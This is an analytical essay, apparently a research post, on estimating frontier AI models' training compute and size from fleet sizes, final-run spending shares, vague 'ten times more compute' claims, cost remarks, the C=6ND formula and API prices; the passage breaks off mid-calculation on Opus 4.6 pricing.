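Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to publish a breakdown of their compute use every two weeks. In their made-up example, 64% goes to R&D that makes models more capable, 4% to other R&D, 19% to serving customers and 4% to classifiers that detect misuse. Another 2% goes to serving customers whose conversations the lab later trains on. The remaining 7% is idle, made up of spare chips, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use.

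Even this breakdown wouldn't show how much compute went into a model. It has no separate entry for final training runs, and it groups the answers a model generates during RL, which are part of its training compute, with the work of the company's internal coding agents. The breakdown would also be hard to verify. Dean and Larsen think auditors with access to a company's logs, which outsiders don't have, could keep the error to about 6% if the company were trying to cheat, but only with extra safeguards.

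Anthropic has released one real figure of this kind. In September 2026, it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, partly to show how it allocates its compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July. The share was about 12% within the R&D that AI itself carried out. Anthropic described these figures as conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute for its safety classifiers.

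The 6% figure is almost no help in estimating the size of a Claude model, because the other 94% could have been one enormous training run or thousands of experiments. A single week is also a poor sample, since a lab uses its chips very differently in the middle of a large run than it does just after finishing one.

Anthropic measured Claude as leading about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Agents run on chips, so they have probably used a growing share of R&D compute. If so, older figures for the share that goes to final training runs could be too high for 2026.

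### What share of R&D spending goes to final training runs?

The best evidence is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which compares three companies.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
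| Final runs, share of R&D | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share listing documents, and OpenAI's comes from press reports. Because companies pay for a model's computing before they release it, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, that meant models released between April 2024 and March 2025, such as GPT-4.5. The figures for final runs exclude "derisking runs", Epoch AI's term for the experiments a lab does to prepare for a final run.

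To work out what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu used the hardware formula backwards:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu took each model's training compute from Epoch's database and assumed that the Chinese companies used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They also assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. The same number of operations in RL, at 5% utilisation, would cost $11 million. The RL part of the calculation is especially uncertain because their article gives two ranges for RL utilisation, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

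Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little about it for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu put its cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, so it could have taken anywhere from 4% to 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound of sorts, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but couldn't remove the research behind them.

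That interval extends by nearly a factor of two in each direction, about what the assumed ranges for price and utilisation would produce alone. Denain and Wu applied the same price and utilisation to every model within each of their 50,000 simulations, so errors in these inputs don't average out across models. Z.ai's 12.3% depends on the same assumptions, and a similar margin would give a range of about 6% to 24%.

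The R&D totals also have problems. Z.ai's total includes only the computing it bought from others, not its own machines, which makes the share for final runs look too large. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives R&D compute spending of $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024, one of these figures is wrong. If it is the twelve-month figure, the 22.6% is too high.

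OpenAI's 9.6% has a different weakness. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute, so the cost of its final runs is itself an outside estimate. An analyst who uses the 9.6% to estimate another closed model's training compute is relying on earlier guesses about models such as GPT-4.5, and if those guesses were too high, the new estimate will be too.

These percentages also cover all of a company's released models together, and only released ones. Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, so its cost would count as other R&D, not as a final run. A rival's largest run of the year could be left out of the final-run percentage for the same reason.

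Final runs' share of the operations is also larger than their 10% share of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Suppose final runs achieve 40% utilisation and the rest of R&D averages 20%. Final runs that take 10% of the chip-hours would then perform 18% of the operations. The 10% is still the right figure for an estimate that starts from a number of chips, as long as it is combined with the final run's utilisation.

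Denain and Wu suggest that the share might differ between companies because a lab at the frontier has to find out for itself which ideas work, while one that is behind can copy and spend more of its budget on actual training. MiniMax fits this pattern, especially as Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The theory is plausible, but data from three companies with such wide margins of error can't support it much.

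### From a fleet to one model

Consider a hypothetical lab that uses an average of 1 million H100e over a year. If every chip trained models all year in BF16 at 40% utilisation, the fleet would perform 1.25×10^28 FLOP. Now suppose that 60% of the fleet does R&D, that final runs take 10% of R&D, and that the largest model takes half of the compute for final runs:

1.25×10^28 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 3.7×10^26 FLOP

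The largest model gets 3% of the fleet's computing capacity for the year. This result is very sensitive to the three shares used to calculate it, and each of them could easily be different.

| | R&D | Final runs, share of R&D | Largest model, share of final runs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5% | 20% | 6×10^25 |
| Central | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3.7×10^26 |
| High | 80% | 25% | 80% | 2.0×10^27 |

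The high estimate is 32 times the low one, even when the analyst knows the fleet's exact size. The calculation also has to start from the average capacity for the year. OpenAI's year-end total for 2025 was about twice its average for that year, so starting from the year-end total would double every number in the last column.

The third share is the hardest to guess because it depends on the lab's plans. In the central case, the lab has 60,000 H100e-years for all its final runs, enough for 7.5×10^26 FLOP. It could use all of this on one model by running 219,000 H100e for 100 days. Or it could train 15 models with 5×10^25 FLOP each, using fewer than 15,000 H100e per model for 100 days. The lab's power consumption, its cloud bill and the satellite images would be the same in either case.

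These numbers help reconcile Anthropic's spending with its statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 8,000 H100e-years at 40% utilisation, or 0.7% of what Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, it would cost around $94 million. By You's figures, Anthropic spends more than that on computing and infrastructure each day.

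### Does a large cluster mean a large run?

One objection is that a company that builds a large cluster presumably plans to use its chips together. Fast connections between tens of thousands of chips are expensive, and a lab doesn't need all of them to answer customers' questions or run small experiments. On this view, the size of the cluster suggests what the company intends, and in any case it sets an upper limit on what the company can do.

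Meta's record gives some support to the first half of this argument. In 2024 Meta announced two training clusters of 24,000 H100s each and released Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained on about 16,000. Its next cluster had 100,000 H100s, and the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. An analyst who expected runs to fill the clusters would have overestimated the number of chips by factors of about 1.5 and 3. Starting from everything Meta owned, over 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, would have given an estimate more than 20 times too high. So a cluster that a company says is for training is far better evidence of a run's size than the company's total fleet.

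But companies can change how they use their computing capacity. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models and rented it to Anthropic less than two years after it opened. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, even though its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch attributes this to the good results OpenAI was getting from the later stages of training and to competition, which left it little time to scale those stages up. Anyone who inferred a larger model from the larger budget would have been wrong about the direction of the change.

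A company may also train a model outside its own data centers. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s in partnership with Oracle, so an outsider who watched only xAI's own sites would have missed the training run.

The upper limit is valid, but for a large lab it is too high to be much use. A safe limit has to assume the most favourable conditions, such as the whole fleet training one model in FP8 for 120 days at 50% utilisation. For the hypothetical lab with 1 million H100e, that gives 10^28 FLOP, 27 times the central estimate for its largest model.

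For a small company, the limit can rule out a large training run. If MiniMax had spent its entire $141 million on a single model, at the lowest price and highest utilisation in Denain and Wu's ranges, it would have reached about 1.2×10^26 FLOP in BF16. So if the spending figure is roughly right, MiniMax can't have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP in that period.

Even then, the limit applies only to the company's own computing. A developer can start from a model that someone else has pretrained, as Thomson Reuters did with Alibaba's Qwen, or train on a stronger model's answers. The resulting model may be much more capable than one would expect from the developer's chips.

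## What does a company mean by "ten times more compute"?

Labs sometimes say that a new model took ten times more compute than the last one. An analyst with an estimate for the last model can then multiply it by ten, without knowing how many chips the lab has or how it divides them. But the lab often doesn't specify which earlier model is the baseline, which stage of training grew, or whether the figure describes the training run or the hardware. Depending on these details, "ten times more compute" can mean ten times the training compute or only 45% more.

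### How much can one "10×" vary?

Suppose a lab's last model took 10^26 FLOP, 95% for pretraining and 5% for RL, and the lab announces a successor with "10× more compute".

| What grew tenfold | Training compute of the new model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| RL only | 1.45×10^26 |
| The whole run, compared with an older model that took 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 |
| Effective compute, if better methods supply a factor of three | 3.3×10^26 |
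| The cluster, if the lab uses half of it for a run of the same length | 5×10^26 |
| Pretraining only | 9.55×10^26 |
| The whole run | 10^27 |

(The cluster row assumes that the last model used all of the old cluster.) If only one stage grew, the total grows by:

growth in total = 1 + share × (multiple − 1)

The share is the part of the old model's compute that went to that stage. If RL had a 5% share and grew tenfold, total compute would grow by a factor of 1.45. RL would then make up about a third of the total, so a second tenfold rise in RL would multiply the total by 4.1. A lab could therefore make the same announcement two years in a row when the increases in total compute were very different.

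Sometimes even the company making the comparison doesn't know the baseline. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI had never published GPT-4's total. Epoch AI estimates that total at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so 40% would be about 8.4×10^24. That is less than the 10^25 Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch recorded 10^25 for Inflection-2.5 instead.

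Companies can also disagree about what counts as training. Epoch AI's totals exclude the compute used to generate synthetic text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of the pretraining compute. A lab that started counting this work could announce a larger multiple without changing its final training run.

### Was it Grok 3's training run or xAI's cluster that grew tenfold?

Versions of the same multiple circulated around the launch of xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

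| Source of the claim | What grew | Baseline | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's post before the launch | Pretraining | Grok 2 | 10 |
| Launch livestream | Training | Grok 2 | 10–15 |
| xAI's written announcement | Training | "previous state-of-the-art models" | 10 |
| Press account | The supercomputer | xAI's previous one | 10, or closer to 15 |

Musk's post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, is the clearest because it gives both the stage and the baseline. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) gives the wider range. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) has the vaguest baseline and doesn't name the models or even the companies. R&D World applied the multiple to the Colossus cluster instead of the model.

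The training run's compute and the cluster's chip count could both have grown tenfold, but for different reasons. Grok 2 used 20,000 H100s. Fortune (2024) reported that Colossus had 100,000 when it opened, and xAI later doubled it to 200,000 chips, ten times the number used for Grok 2. If xAI pretrained Grok 3 on the original 100,000, it had only five times as many chips as for Grok 2 and would have needed a run about twice as long to reach ten times the compute.

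Epoch's estimate for Grok 2 is 3.0×10^25 FLOP, so Musk's post implies about 3×10^26 for Grok 3. Epoch's mid-2025 estimate for Grok 3 was 4.6×10^26, about 15 times Grok 2 and the top of the livestream's range. R&D World gives a reported total of 200 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is 2.8×10^26 FLOP in BF16 or 5.7×10^26 in FP8. A tenfold rise therefore fits BF16 training at ordinary utilisation, while Epoch's Grok 3 figure would need either FP8 or about 65% utilisation in BF16. The tenfold figure looks more likely, but Epoch's estimates for both models rely partly on statements from xAI and Musk, so they are not an independent check.

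The vague baseline adds only modest uncertainty. Epoch's estimates for the leading models before Grok 3 include 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o and 5.0×10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Ten times any of them is between 2×10^26 and 5×10^26 FLOP.

### Ten times more reinforcement learning

For Grok 4, the tenfold rise was in reinforcement learning (RL). Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The opening slide of the launch livestream showed the same amount of pretraining for both models. xAI wrote in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale".

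If "pretraining scale" means that RL used as many operations as pretraining, and pretraining took 3×10^26 FLOP, then Grok 4 took about 6×10^26 FLOP in total. Grok 3's RL would have used a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, so total compute grew 1.8-fold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But xAI may have meant that RL took as much chip time as pretraining, and RL typically achieves only a third or a quarter of pretraining's utilisation. In that case, Grok 4's RL would have added about 9×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 3.9×10^26, or 1.3 times Grok 3's total.

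xAI added another complication by reporting a sixfold gain in the "compute efficiency" of its training. It described this as something that made the larger run possible, which suggests that the tenfold rise was in actual operations or chip time. If the tenfold figure already included the efficiency gain, actual RL compute would have grown only 1.7-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP in total, which falls between the two readings of "pretraining scale". It also estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague". At 40% utilisation in BF16, those hours would supply only 3.5×10^26 FLOP, so Epoch presumably assumed higher utilisation or a lower-precision number format for part of the work.

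OpenAI gave even less detail about o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. A chart in the April 2025 livestream for o3's release plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and showed o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't say which compute they meant. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 1/10,000 of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. If the chart had shown total compute and o3 had taken 10^26 FLOP, that early version would have had only 10^22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute, and should have done very poorly on AIME.

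The increase in o3's total training compute therefore depends on how much RL o1 had received. Other reasoning models are little help in estimating this, because the share of training compute used for RL varies widely among them.

| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | Up by less than 0.1% |
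| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | Up by less than 9% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Probably under 10% | Multiplied by at most 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Multiplied by 2.5 |

Epoch and writers from Google DeepMind guessed the figure for o1, assuming that OpenAI had built it on GPT-4o. Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron needed little RL partly because they had first been trained on the answers of other reasoning models. OpenAI couldn't do that with o1, so o1's share was probably much higher than theirs.

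Later evidence supports Epoch's reading of the chart. OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. The Japanese site oaoage lists losses of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, 0.902 for o3, and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained at a larger scale. If o3 had received ten times o1's pretraining compute, its loss should have been clearly lower.

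Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an extreme example of how little a tenfold increase could cost. In January 2025 he wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains". For a model whose training otherwise cost $30 million, that increase would add 3% to the bill. Epoch wasn't sure whether Amodei had a particular model in mind.

### What did the whale and GPT-4.5's name tell outsiders?

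In May 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the supercomputers Microsoft had built for OpenAI to sea animals: a shark for GPT-3, an orca for GPT-4 and a whale for the newest system. His slide had no numbers, and the animals don't give a usable multiple, because a blue whale is roughly three or four times as long as an orca but perhaps 20 times as heavy.

Analysts identified the whale as a site near Phoenix with three buildings of 48 MW each. If the 48 MW is IT power, Epoch's figure of 1,453 watts per H100 gives about 99,000 chips across the site, close to the reported 100,000. Their combined peak speed in 16-bit formats would be about 13 times that of the 25,000 A100s reportedly used for GPT-4.

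However, Scott was describing a machine, which OpenAI could use for several models or for inference. The identification is also only a likely guess. If it is right, the site held about a quarter of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. According to Epoch, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so the whale would have been a misleading measure of the next numbered GPT model.

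*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion with GPT-4.5's developers, quotes one of them as describing "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". The half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would then be a factor of ten, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. Ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10^26 FLOP.

The convention is loose, and the developer didn't say whether it refers to raw compute. Training compute rose about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on Epoch's figures, not the 100-fold the convention implies. In mid-2025 Epoch listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4, but it inferred that figure from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and the 90% interval reached a factor of 5. In its notes on another model, Epoch also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" in scale, which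 fits 2×10^26 FLOP better. The higher figure seems more likely, but the name and the test scores aren't enough to confirm it.

### Can "4× effective compute" be turned into FLOP?

Raw compute is the number of operations. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. If a new design reaches the same result with a fifth of the operations, each of its operations counts as five.

Raw compute and effective compute can differ greatly. Epoch AI guesses that o1 needed less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, but o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to a major advance in method. Spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little, so o1 was a large step up from GPT-4o in effective compute.

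In 2024, Anthropic's safety policy called for a full set of safety tests once a new model passed a threshold of four times more effective compute. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it said the model had not passed the threshold, although it had solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Some readers took this improvement as a sign that the threshold was too high.

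The announcement also looked like a clue to Sonnet's training compute. Epoch puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, so four times that is 6.4×10^25. Whether this is an upper limit for Sonnet depends on the definition of effective compute, which forum analysts disputed using an example like this one:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Raw compute (FLOP) | Compute an efficiently proportioned model would need to match it |
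|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 |
| B | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 |
| C | 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.08×10^25 | 1.08×10^25 |

All three models have the same design. Models A and C have about the best balance of parameters and tokens for their compute. Model B is smaller and is trained on far more text than is efficient. Developers often accept this because small models are cheaper to run. Model B performs about as well as A but takes three times the compute to train.

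One side defined effective compute as raw compute multiplied by any gain from a better design. There is no such gain here, so effective compute equals raw compute and triples from A to B and again from B to C. A lab that compared each model only with the previous one would never reach a fourfold trigger, even though C took nine times as much compute as A. The other side defined effective compute by performance, as in the last column. By that definition, it stays the same from A to B, then rises ninefold from B to C, which triggers the tests.

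The performance definition is better for safety testing, because the tests then come when the model improves, but worse for an outsider trying to recover FLOP. Sonnet was smaller than Opus and was probably trained on more text than was efficient, as B was. If its raw compute was three times its effective compute, the limit rises from 6.4×10^25 to 1.9×10^26 FLOP. Under the other definition, better methods would lower the limit to less than 6.4×10^25. The participants knew of no detailed public account of Anthropic's calculation, so they couldn't derive a reliable figure from the announcement.

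One of them recalled that Anthropic relied mainly on training loss to predict performance. But loss "does not depend on the second stage of training", as Kaplan puts it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Estimating effective compute from loss would therefore miss the improvement in the Sonnets and rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

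The gap between raw and effective compute also matters for newer models. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov guesses that pretraining methods introduced in 2026 give about three times the effective compute. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, a model of the same quality would take about 10^26 FLOP with those methods. A lab could then truthfully announce "three times more effective compute" for a training run that used no more operations than its last one.

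### From a training cost to an upper figure

An executive's remark about cost raises similar questions. An analyst can turn it into training compute by running the previous section's cost formula backwards.

In June 2024 Amodei indicated that then-current models cost about $100 million to train, and Nesov applied this figure to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At $2 per H100-hour, $100 million rents 50 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation in BF16 gives about 7×10^25 FLOP. Nesov then observed that $2 was below Amazon's prices, and that at those prices Sonnet might have taken at most 4×10^25 FLOP. He didn't state the price, but his lower estimate implies about $3.60 an hour.

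Amodei was more specific in January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". He also denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved, which rules out a costlier hidden "teacher" model.

| Cost of training | FLOP at $2.00 per H100-hour | FLOP at $3.60 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.4×10^25 | 7.9×10^24 |
| $30 million | 2.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
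| $50 million | 3.6×10^25 | 2.0×10^25 |
| $100 million | 7.1×10^25 | 4.0×10^25 |

Nesov's upper figure held up, partly because two errors cancelled out. The $100 million was too high for this model, and $3.60 was probably well above what Anthropic paid. Epoch puts Anthropic's price at the end of 2024 at $1.95. At that price, $100 million would have bought 7.3×10^25 FLOP, nearly twice Nesov's limit.

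Even the more specific remark is imprecise, because Amodei didn't say whether the cost included failed runs, data or staff, and "a few" could mean two or five. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic also said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, Epoch's compute estimate ranges from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26, a factor of nine.

In late 2024, Anthropic had announced that a new Amazon cluster would deliver "more than five times the computing power" used for its current leading models, which implied a much higher estimate. Nesov estimated the cluster at the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, which put the earlier hardware at about 50,000. Training on that many chips for two to four months gives 1–2×10^26 FLOP. Four months would have cost about $300 million at $2 per chip-hour, so Nesov suggested that the multiple referred to Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic hadn't released. The cost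 remark was a much better guide to Sonnet's compute.

### Which multiples deserve trust?

A company can mislead without saying anything false, because it chooses which multiple to announce. xAI could have said that Grok 4 took less than twice as much compute as Grok 3, and OpenAI could probably have said the same of o3 relative to o1. Both instead publicised the tenfold rise in compute for RL, the stage that had grown fastest. When a company doesn't name the stage, it is safer to assume that it picked the fastest-growing one.

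xAI had an obvious reason to stress size. When Colossus opened, Musk called it "the most powerful AI training system in the world", and a large multiple for Grok 3 made the investment look worthwhile. Anthropic has more reason to look efficient. Amodei's remark about Sonnet's cost came in an essay responding to DeepSeek, whose cheap training had impressed many people, and a low figure made Anthropic look competitive.

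The same suspicion applies to McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and efficiency appeals to investors. He is unlikely to have given a low figure to help Anthropic avoid regulation, because IT之家 reports that he supported lowering the compute threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10^25 FLOP and expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. His statement is also harder to misread than a multiple because it gives an absolute number, and he later clarified that the number includes RL.

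Musk's post about Grok 3 comes closest of these multiples to being usable by itself, because it names both the training stage and the baseline. Most of the remaining error comes from the estimate of Grok 2's compute. If that estimate is off by a factor of two, the estimate for Grok 3 will be too.

Cursor said that it trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, according to Digital Applied (2026). It also said that Composer 1.5's post-training used more compute than its pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL and it only just exceeded pretraining, Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as its pretraining, and total compute grew by a factor of about 1.9 (2 ÷ 1.05) between the two models. Anyone who knew the pretraining compute could convert that ratio into FLOP.

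## How is a model's size worked out, and what can cross-check it?

To turn training compute into a number of parameters, an analyst has to guess how many tokens the developer used for each parameter. The calculation starts from the counting formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is pretraining compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer used k tokens per active parameter, then D = kN and C = 6kN². Solving for N gives:

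N = √(C ÷ 6k)

Nesov's original guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, restated in backslashN's thread, started from 3×10^26 FLOP. That is roughly what 50,000 H100s would perform in three months in FP8 at 40% utilisation. Nesov assumed 120 tokens per active parameter:

√(3×10^26 ÷ (6 × 120)) ≈ 6.5×10^11

The result is about 650 billion active parameters, trained on about 77 trillion tokens. (Nesov has since lowered the estimate.)

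| Tokens per active parameter (k) | N if C = 10^26 | N if C = 3×10^26 | N if C = 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 40 | 650 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 120 | 370 billion | 650 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 240 | 260 billion | 460 billion | 830 billion |
| 480 | 190 billion | 320 billion | 590 billion |

Because of the square root, a tenfold error in compute changes the estimated size only 3.2-fold. A tenfold error in k has the same effect and is also easy to make, and outsiders have even less evidence about k than about compute.

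The formula also applies only to pretraining compute. If half of a model's training compute went to RL and the analyst used the total, the estimated size would be 1.4 times what it should be.

### How many tokens per parameter?

Developers call a model compute-optimal if it has the best balance of parameters and training tokens for its compute. In its 2022 work on Chinchilla, DeepMind put this ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, far more text than an earlier rule recommended.

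In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Nesov gets the ratio of 120 by combining two other results. Nesov reads Meta's report on Llama 3 as supporting about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, and a January 2025 paper as finding that the best ratio is higher for sparse models. It is three times as high with eight total parameters per active one, which gives 120, and six times as high with 30, which gives 240.

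One commenter on Nesov's post cited a newer scaling law, Farseer, to argue that k, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, rises with compute. Nesov expects the ratio to stay roughly stable, and replied that Farseer extrapolates from experiments of at most 3×10^21 FLOP. The training compute guessed for Opus 4 is 100,000 times larger. If the commenter is right, k should be above 120 and the model should have fewer than 650 billion parameters.

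Developers can also run short of text. *Slowdown After 2028* cites two large disclosed training datasets, 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For Nesov's version of Opus 4, Anthropic would have needed about twice as much text, or would have had to use the same text twice. Repetition does little harm at first. The essay cites experiments in which training on the same data about five times was not meaningfully worse than training on five times as much new data.

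For larger runs, Nesov assumes that a developer short of text will partly repeat it and partly build a bigger model. With 6×10^27 FLOP, the formula gives 2.9 trillion active parameters and 350 trillion tokens, which is 1.75 times the 200 trillion unique tokens Nesov assumes exist. Nesov splits this factor equally between the two remedies, so the developer uses the text 1.32 times and the model grows by the same factor, to 3.8 trillion active parameters.

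### Does the formula work on models of known size?

Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists the compute, tokens and parameters of models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate them. The table shows the formula applied to five of these models, using 40 tokens per parameter for the dense models and 240 for DeepSeek-V3, which is sparse.

| Model | Actual tokens per active parameter | Actual active parameters | Formula's estimate | Estimate ÷ actual |
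|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 26 | 340 billion | 270 billion | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 405 billion | 400 billion | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 70 billion | 180 billion | 2.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 235 | 123 billion | 300 billion | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 37 billion | 49 billion | 1.3 |

The match for Llama 3.1 405B is a weak test of Nesov's assumptions, because Nesov took the ratio of 40 from Meta's report on that family of models. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which has 7.5 total parameters per active one, is better evidence for them. Tencent used 135 tokens per active parameter, close to Nesov's figure of 120.

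The large errors are overestimates caused by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal so that it is cheaper to run. Halving a model's size with the same training compute requires doubling the tokens, which quadruples k. Meta used almost ten times as much compute for Llama 3 70B as for Llama 2 70B. The formula would predict a model about three times as large, but Meta used all of the extra compute to train on more text.

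Overtraining has become more common. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in downloadable models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. If closed models followed the same trend, an analyst using a year-old ratio would overestimate their size by a factor of about 1.8.

### Old models and large teachers

A lab can also resume pretraining on an old model. If Anthropic had trained a 650-billion-parameter model on another 77 trillion tokens, its total compute would have doubled to 6×10^26 FLOP and the formula would give 910 billion parameters, although the model would still have 650 billion. Nesov thinks the loss figures published in late 2026 make it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic resume pretraining on old models. If so, the formula may fit only one version in a series of releases, with the later ones overtrained.

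In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, for example on text the larger model generated. The small model may perform much better than its own size and compute would suggest. If an analyst's hardware estimate includes the chips that trained the larger model, the formula will give a size that matches neither model.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has distilled a model. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, thought that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably been distilled. A month later, Amodei denied that a larger model had been involved in training Sonnet.

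### From active to total parameters

The formula gives active parameters only. In a sparse model, or "mixture of experts", the total can be many times larger. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 downloadable models, which use between 2.9% and 20.8% of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, or 3.7%. At the percentages in Raschka's list, 650 billion active parameters would imply a total of between 3.1 and 22 trillion.

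For the largest closed models, Nesov usually assumes eight total parameters per active one, or 12.5% active, which would give a total of 5.2 trillion. The original guess for Opus 4 was lower, at about 3 trillion, or 4.6 total parameters per active one, because Nesov thought the model had to fit in the memory of one group of linked Amazon chips. Most large downloadable models have a much smaller share of their parameters active. Many of these models are Chinese, and Nesov argues that the Chinese ones are a poor guide to Anthropic's. On this view, a Chinese developer makes its model as large as its inference hardware allows, about 1 trillion parameters in total, but lacks the compute to train or run one with many of them active. A lab with more compute would choose a higher active share, because that improves quality when the total is fixed. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published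 anything that would confirm it.

Even disclosed totals can be ambiguous. Raschka's figure of 552 billion parameters for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash leaves out another 196 billion in a separate memory component. The model also uses 16 billion active parameters to generate text but only 8 billion to process input.

### What do prices reveal?

A lab has to run its models at a cost that customers will cover, so prices provide a check that doesn't depend on how the lab trained them. Reading a customer's text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Therefore:

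active parameters = price per token × (1 − profit margin) × FLOP per dollar ÷ 2

Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6. Suppose it runs the model in FP8 on H100s that cost $2 an hour. The estimate then depends on the profit margin and the utilisation:

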